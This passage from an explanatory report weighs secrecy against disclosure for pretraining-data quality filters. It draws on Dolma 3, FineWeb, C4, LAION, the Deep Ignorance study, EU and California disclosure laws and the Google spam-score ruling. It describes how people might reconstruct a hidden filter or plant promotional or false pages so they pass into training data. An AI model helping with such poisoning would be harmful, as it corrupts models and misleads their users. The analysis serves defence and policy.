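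If the developer has hidden only a cutoff, comparing the kept and rejected pages reveals it almost exactly. Suppose a public classifier scores pages from 0 to 5 and the developer keeps those above a secret value. That value must lie between the highest score among the rejected pages and the lowest score in the dataset. With a million pages spread evenly over the scale, these two scores would typically differ by about one hundred-thousandth of a point. Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate when Wikipedia had copied each article.

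A hidden classifier is harder to reconstruct, but outsiders could still train a surrogate filter on its decisions. If Ai2 had kept Dolma 3's classifier secret, the published pool and final mix would still have given outsiders trillions of tokens of examples.

Separate coin tosses for each page don't have this weakness. Outsiders could estimate the odds from the released data, but they couldn't predict the next toss. The drawback is that the developer also loses some good pages by chance.

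To keep any other part of a filter secret, a developer has to withhold either the raw pages or the finished dataset. A developer with its own crawler can withhold the raw pages, but one that starts from Common Crawl can't. Withholding the dataset protects the filter but also prevents the kind of public audit that exposed faults in C4 and LAION-5B.

A developer could publish its first filter in full, add a secret second one, and train a new second filter for each dataset it releases. Outsiders could still reconstruct an old secret filter from the data, but replacing it would limit the damage, because the old filter would help them only as far as the new one made similar decisions. The developer could also publish each secret filter after retiring it, since outsiders could already infer much of it from the dataset. Auditors would then have the exact filter instead of an imitation.

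Changing the filter with each release would work only if successive filters really differed, but developers often model a new classifier on an old one, as Ai2 did with DCLM's classifier. Developers would also have to repeat expensive tests for every release to make each filter different but equally good.

### Publishing the rules later

Filters published after the last crawl can't help anyone alter pages already in the archive. Dolma 3's crawls end in December 2024 and Ai2 published its filters in 2025, so seeders couldn't have used the published filters to get pages into that dataset. However, they could have tested pages in 2024 against DCLM's classifier once it was public. Graf and colleagues tested pages from a year after Dolma 3's last crawl, so their inclusion probability is an estimate for a future dataset that reuses the filters.

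This timing protects FineWeb less, because Hugging Face kept adding new crawls after publishing its rules. Delay also works only if the developer has saved the content, and LAION had not saved its pictures.

Delay mainly hinders people looking for faults. The audit of C4 was already slow to appear, and withholding the blocklist for another year would have given more developers time to build on the filtered data. A developer could release the dataset immediately and the rules later, which would at least let outsiders search the text. However, outsiders could also use the data to work out the rules before their release.

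### What Deep Ignorance released and withheld

Hiding the rejected pages can matter more than hiding the filter when the pages themselves are dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter meant to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. The open research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford collaborated on the study.

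The filter first checks each document for words from a list of 6,178 technical terms. If it finds at least two, a small classifier decides whether to remove the document. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every such document, which took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. This lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related biology from about 43% to 35%, where guessing would score 25%. Its general knowledge barely changed.

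O'Brien and colleagues released their code, their models and the method for building the filter, including the classifier's cutoffs. Their paper includes a random sample of 100 terms from the list and the instructions they gave a language model to produce the list. They withheld "our dataset of filtered pretraining data" "in an abundance of caution". That dataset could be either the documents they removed or the ones they kept.

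If the part kept secret is the removed documents, there is a good reason to withhold them. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding enough good text could become the main difficulty for an attacker, and note that the makers of the biology test reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. A collection of everything the filter caught might save an attacker some of that work. LAION faced a similar problem when it had to remove illegal images without publishing a list of them.

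Withholding the documents probably doesn't keep the filter secret. The team started from public web text and released the filtering code, so someone with enough computing power could build a similar filter and run it again. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, explains that the group could be "relatively transparent" because the knowledge it filtered out only stands in for dangerous knowledge and isn't unsafe in itself. A team filtering material that is itself dangerous might need to withhold more, and Anthropic released much less of its own weapons filter.

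### Warning the maintainers first

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers first and the public later, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Hall and colleagues contrast this with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once and attackers may act before a fix exists. LAION had advance notice of the expired domains, but it complained that Stanford had given it none about the abuse images.

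Security researchers publish attacks partly to teach the designers of other systems what to avoid, and Hall and colleagues report that the field generally expects such papers to suggest fixes as well. Carlini and colleagues suggested fixes, but they list three image datasets that were still released without hashes after the first version of their paper came out.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on which part of an attack it makes easier. Anthropic defended publishing the 250-document result on the grounds that getting text into a dataset was the harder part. That defence wouldn't have applied to the work by Carlini and colleagues, who studied that harder part, so they had a stronger reason to warn the maintainers before publishing.

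Coordinated disclosure works best when a fix removes the flaw. A software company can release a corrected program, and customers who install it are no longer vulnerable. Correcting a training filter, however, affects only data filtered afterwards. Older copies of the dataset still contain any planted text, and datasets derived from them may too. The original developer may not know who has copies. Carlini and colleagues could count downloads, but they identified users only by their IP addresses.

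Models already trained on the data are even harder to repair because they may need retraining. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 H100 chips for one training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a $476,000 computing contract covered the project's training runs. Commercial models are much larger. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

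Because repairs are expensive after training, developers have more to gain from finding weaknesses beforehand. Many software companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. A developer could offer similar rewards for getting false or promotional pages past a draft filter. Participants could test their text without posting it online by inserting it into stored copies of web pages, as Graf and colleagues did with comments.

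## What the law requires developers to reveal about filtering

Developers can't always keep their filters completely secret. The EU and California now require them to describe their training data, though only in general terms that wouldn't let a seeder calculate a page's score. A US court went further in a case about search, ordering Google to give competitors a spam score for every page in its index. EU law does let search engines withhold information that would help people manipulate their results, which is probably the closest existing rule to the problem of seeders.

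### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and covers general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) has required the companies that provide these models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary and sets a common minimum.

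Providers use the form to describe the types, size and sources of their data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that they must also report some processing measures, including how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content.

Neither of those measures concerns quality. FineWeb's punctuation rule removes pages regardless of copyright status, and a filter for illegal content would let through a legal article recommending a useless blight spray. A provider could probably complete the form without mentioning its heuristic rules or quality classifier. The question about illegal content is more relevant to what went wrong with LAION-5B, but a general answer wouldn't reveal how much a filter had missed.

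The sizes on the form don't show how much the filters removed, either, because the European Commission (2025) asks for general information about the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". Readers can't calculate the share removed from the final size alone. Ai2 published document counts from before and after Dolma 3's early filters, so readers can calculate it for those filters.

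The Act protects trade secrets by limiting how much detail it demands from every provider. A presentation by the AI Office (2025), the Commission body that oversees these models, explained that the summary must be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and that it should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets. A provider therefore has little need to prove that a particular filter is a trade secret. A researcher checking a classifier for dialect bias would learn almost nothing from the summary.

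Annex XI of the Act lists further technical documentation that providers must give the AI Office on request, including "curation methodologies" such as cleaning and filtering. Officials must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. The annex doesn't specifically mention a filter's thresholds or a classifier's weights, so a provider might describe its methods without supplying what someone would need to score a page.

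### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, the requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, even for free. Developers must also post documentation before releasing a new system or a substantial modification.

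AB 2013 comes closer to addressing quality filtering than the EU form does, because it covers data cleaning in general. Developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, and for what purpose. A developer could probably comply by writing that it removed duplicates and low-quality text to improve the model's answers, which would confirm that a filter exists without revealing what it measures or removes. Google's brief description of the filtering for Gemma is more specific than that. Of the three data-processing indicators in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, AB 2013 clearly covers only the one about purpose.

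Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the law asks for "high-level" information without defining the term, and that it has no compliance mechanism or trade-secret protections. The lack of trade-secret protection matters little while a sentence or two about filtering is enough to comply, but it would matter much more if a court required developers to describe their filtering methods.

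### The exemption for search engines

Search engines faced the conflict between disclosure and manipulation long before AI developers did. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) protects businesses that depend on online platforms and search engines. It requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine ranking, so that a hotel, for example, can learn what affects its position.

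Article 5(6) limits this duty. According to Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings*, search engines don't have to disclose their algorithms or information that "with reasonable certainty" would enable people to deceive or harm consumers "through the manipulation of search results". The EU's legal database still listed the regulation as in force in September 2026, although the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to repeal it.

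The regulation is based on the assumption that honest businesses will use what they learn from disclosure to improve their pages. Few authors would improve their pages to pass a training filter, so this argument for disclosure is weaker for training filters.

The wording of Article 5(6) can still be tried on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by replacing "search results" with "training data".

| Information | Exempt as an algorithm? | Exempt because harm is reasonably certain? |
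|---|---|---|
| FineWeb counts lines that end in punctuation | Probably not | No |
| It removes a page if 12% or fewer lines do | Perhaps | No |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours educational writing | Probably not | No |
| The classifier's weights | Yes | Not on current evidence |

The exemption for algorithms doesn't require proof of harm. It would almost certainly let Hugging Face withhold the classifier's weights. It might also cover the exact punctuation cutoff, as a detail of how the algorithm works. Hugging Face would probably still have to disclose that punctuation and educational value affect the outcome, because these are more like main parameters.

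The harm exemption is harder to satisfy. Suppose the firm selling the useless spray reads about the punctuation rule and adds full stops to its product page, making the page more likely to pass that test. Before anyone buys the spray as a result, a crawler has to fetch the page, the other filters have to accept it, and a model has to learn its claim and repeat it to a customer. In search, a customer could click on the page as soon as it rose in the results. The longer chain of events makes it hard to establish with "reasonable certainty" that revealing the rule would lead to harm.

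The classifier's weights would be more useful to the firm, but nobody has measured how much they help people writing whole pages. A developer relying on the harm exemption today would have to argue that manipulation is plausible, which is weaker than showing that harm is reasonably certain.

### Google's spam scores

The dispute over Google's spam scores arose from an antitrust case. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US Justice Department and a group of states then asked him to order Google to share data with its competitors.

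The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025) partly granted a request to make Google share data with competitors. It requires Google to share its spam score for each page in its web index, along with the page's identifier and address, information about duplicates, the times Google first saw and last crawled the page, and a label for the type of device. Each approved competitor gets this data once and pays only what it costs Google to supply it.

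Google doesn't have to share its quality and popularity signals. The remedy was meant to reduce the advantage in user data that Google had gained through its illegal contracts. The court found that Google built its quality measures largely from other sources, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much the popularity signal depended on user data. The court did order Google to share its spam score, because it would help competitors avoid crawling worthless pages. This is slightly odd, since the court conceded in a footnote that the evidence didn't show how much user data went into that score either.

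Competitors will receive the scores but not the program that calculates them. They could use the scores to train a surrogate filter, but it might be a poor one because the data covers only pages in Google's index, which leaves out much of the spam that Google rejected.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, who wrote that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". She argued that a signal loses its value once outsiders know about it. She worried that the scores might leak from a competitor, and that spammers could then look for legitimate websites with low spam scores, buy or hack them, and fill them with spam.

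Reid's example is more convincing than her general claim. A list of trusted addresses would help even a spammer who didn't know how Google calculates the scores. The published lists of image addresses that Carlini and colleagues studied had a similar weakness. But a signal can stay useful after people learn about it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that PageRank is now widely known, and Google still uses it as a key measure of quality. The court also found that Google had given Yahoo Japan comparable index data under a 2010 agreement, which suggests that confidential sharing can be commercially acceptable.

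Judge Mehta rejected the request in May 2026 without deciding whether leaked spam scores would cause the harm Reid described. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes his view that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference for the harms". According to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*, the licence terms, the security safeguards and the identity of the competitors were still unsettled. Google can ask again once they are settled.

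The appeal may also change the order. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, reports that both sides asked to argue the appeal as early as 9 December 2026.

### Conditions on sharing with competitors

The judge addressed some of the risk of leaks by limiting who can receive the data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (December 2025) requires a competitor to meet data-security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising.

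Google (2025) argued that letting competitors sell or share the index data would harm users' privacy and security. The judge agreed to prohibit both unless he or the technical committee that helps enforce the judgment gives permission. He also required competitors to requalify every year. The plaintiffs wanted investigations only when there were grounds for suspicion, but he thought those might come too late to prevent harm. The same concern applies to a training filter, because a developer can't take back a leaked classifier.

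Google's spam scores could also reach AI companies. The licence lets competitors use the data for AI products that answer questions, and the judge expected OpenAI to requalify easily. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the licence as allowing competitors to improve their algorithms if the result is a competing product. A company might therefore be allowed to use the scores to select training text, although the court's stated reason for sharing them was to improve crawling. If a company used them this way, a leak could help seeders as well as search spammers.

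These safeguards take time to set up. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) was still resolving disagreements about how the committee would handle complaints and how much of other companies' confidential information Google could see. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge expressed concern about continuing delays in the preparations (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

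### Giving researchers confidential access

None of the EU summary, AB 2013, Article 5(6) or the Google judgment gives independent researchers a way to examine a secret filter. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, offers a possible model because it lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results. A company can object that access would create serious security weaknesses or expose trade secrets, but it must then suggest another way to provide suitable data.

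The four kinds of recipient therefore get different information under different conditions.

| Recipient | Legal example | What it receives | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | EU summary, AB 2013 | General descriptions of training data | None |
| A regulator | Annex XI of the AI Act | Curation methods, including filtering | Confidentiality |
| A competitor | Google judgment | Spam scores for indexed pages | Security standards, yearly approval and a licence |
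| A vetted researcher | Digital Services Act | Data from large platforms and search engines | Independence, data security and published results |

The Digital Services Act covers online services, so a similar scheme for training filters would probably need a new law or a voluntary agreement. Researchers with confidential access could repeat the dialect audit of C4 on a secret filter and publish the percentages without releasing the classifier. The scheme would need to keep the filter and the data and let other teams check earlier findings, so that errors could be corrected, as they were in C4's figures.

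### Proving a trade secret or a security risk

A developer might refuse disclosure because it would help competitors or because it would help seeders. These claims need different evidence.

Under EU or US law, a company claiming a trade secret generally has to show that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Evidence could include the cost of developing a filter and a record of who can use it. None of this shows that a seeder would benefit from seeing the filter.

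If a company claims that disclosing its filter would weaken security, the useful evidence is how much more planted text gets through when the people planting it know the filter's details than when they know only what they can learn from public filters. The company could measure this by giving one group of testers access to its classifier and another group only public classifiers, then comparing how many of each group's pages pass.

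Some information would support one claim but not the other. A record of failed filtering experiments could help a competitor while giving a seeder very little information about which pages get in. A company that used DCLM's classifier unchanged couldn't claim the classifier itself as a trade secret, since anyone can download it, but revealing that the company used it would still help a seeder, who would then know which score to calculate.

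Google argued that disclosing its index data would help spammers and let competitors benefit from its years of work. A ban on resale and strict security rules reduce the risk that spammers will obtain the scores, but they don't address the objection about competitors. Both objections are weaker when the disclosure is to a regulator, because officials neither compete with the developer nor plant text. The main remaining risk is a leak.
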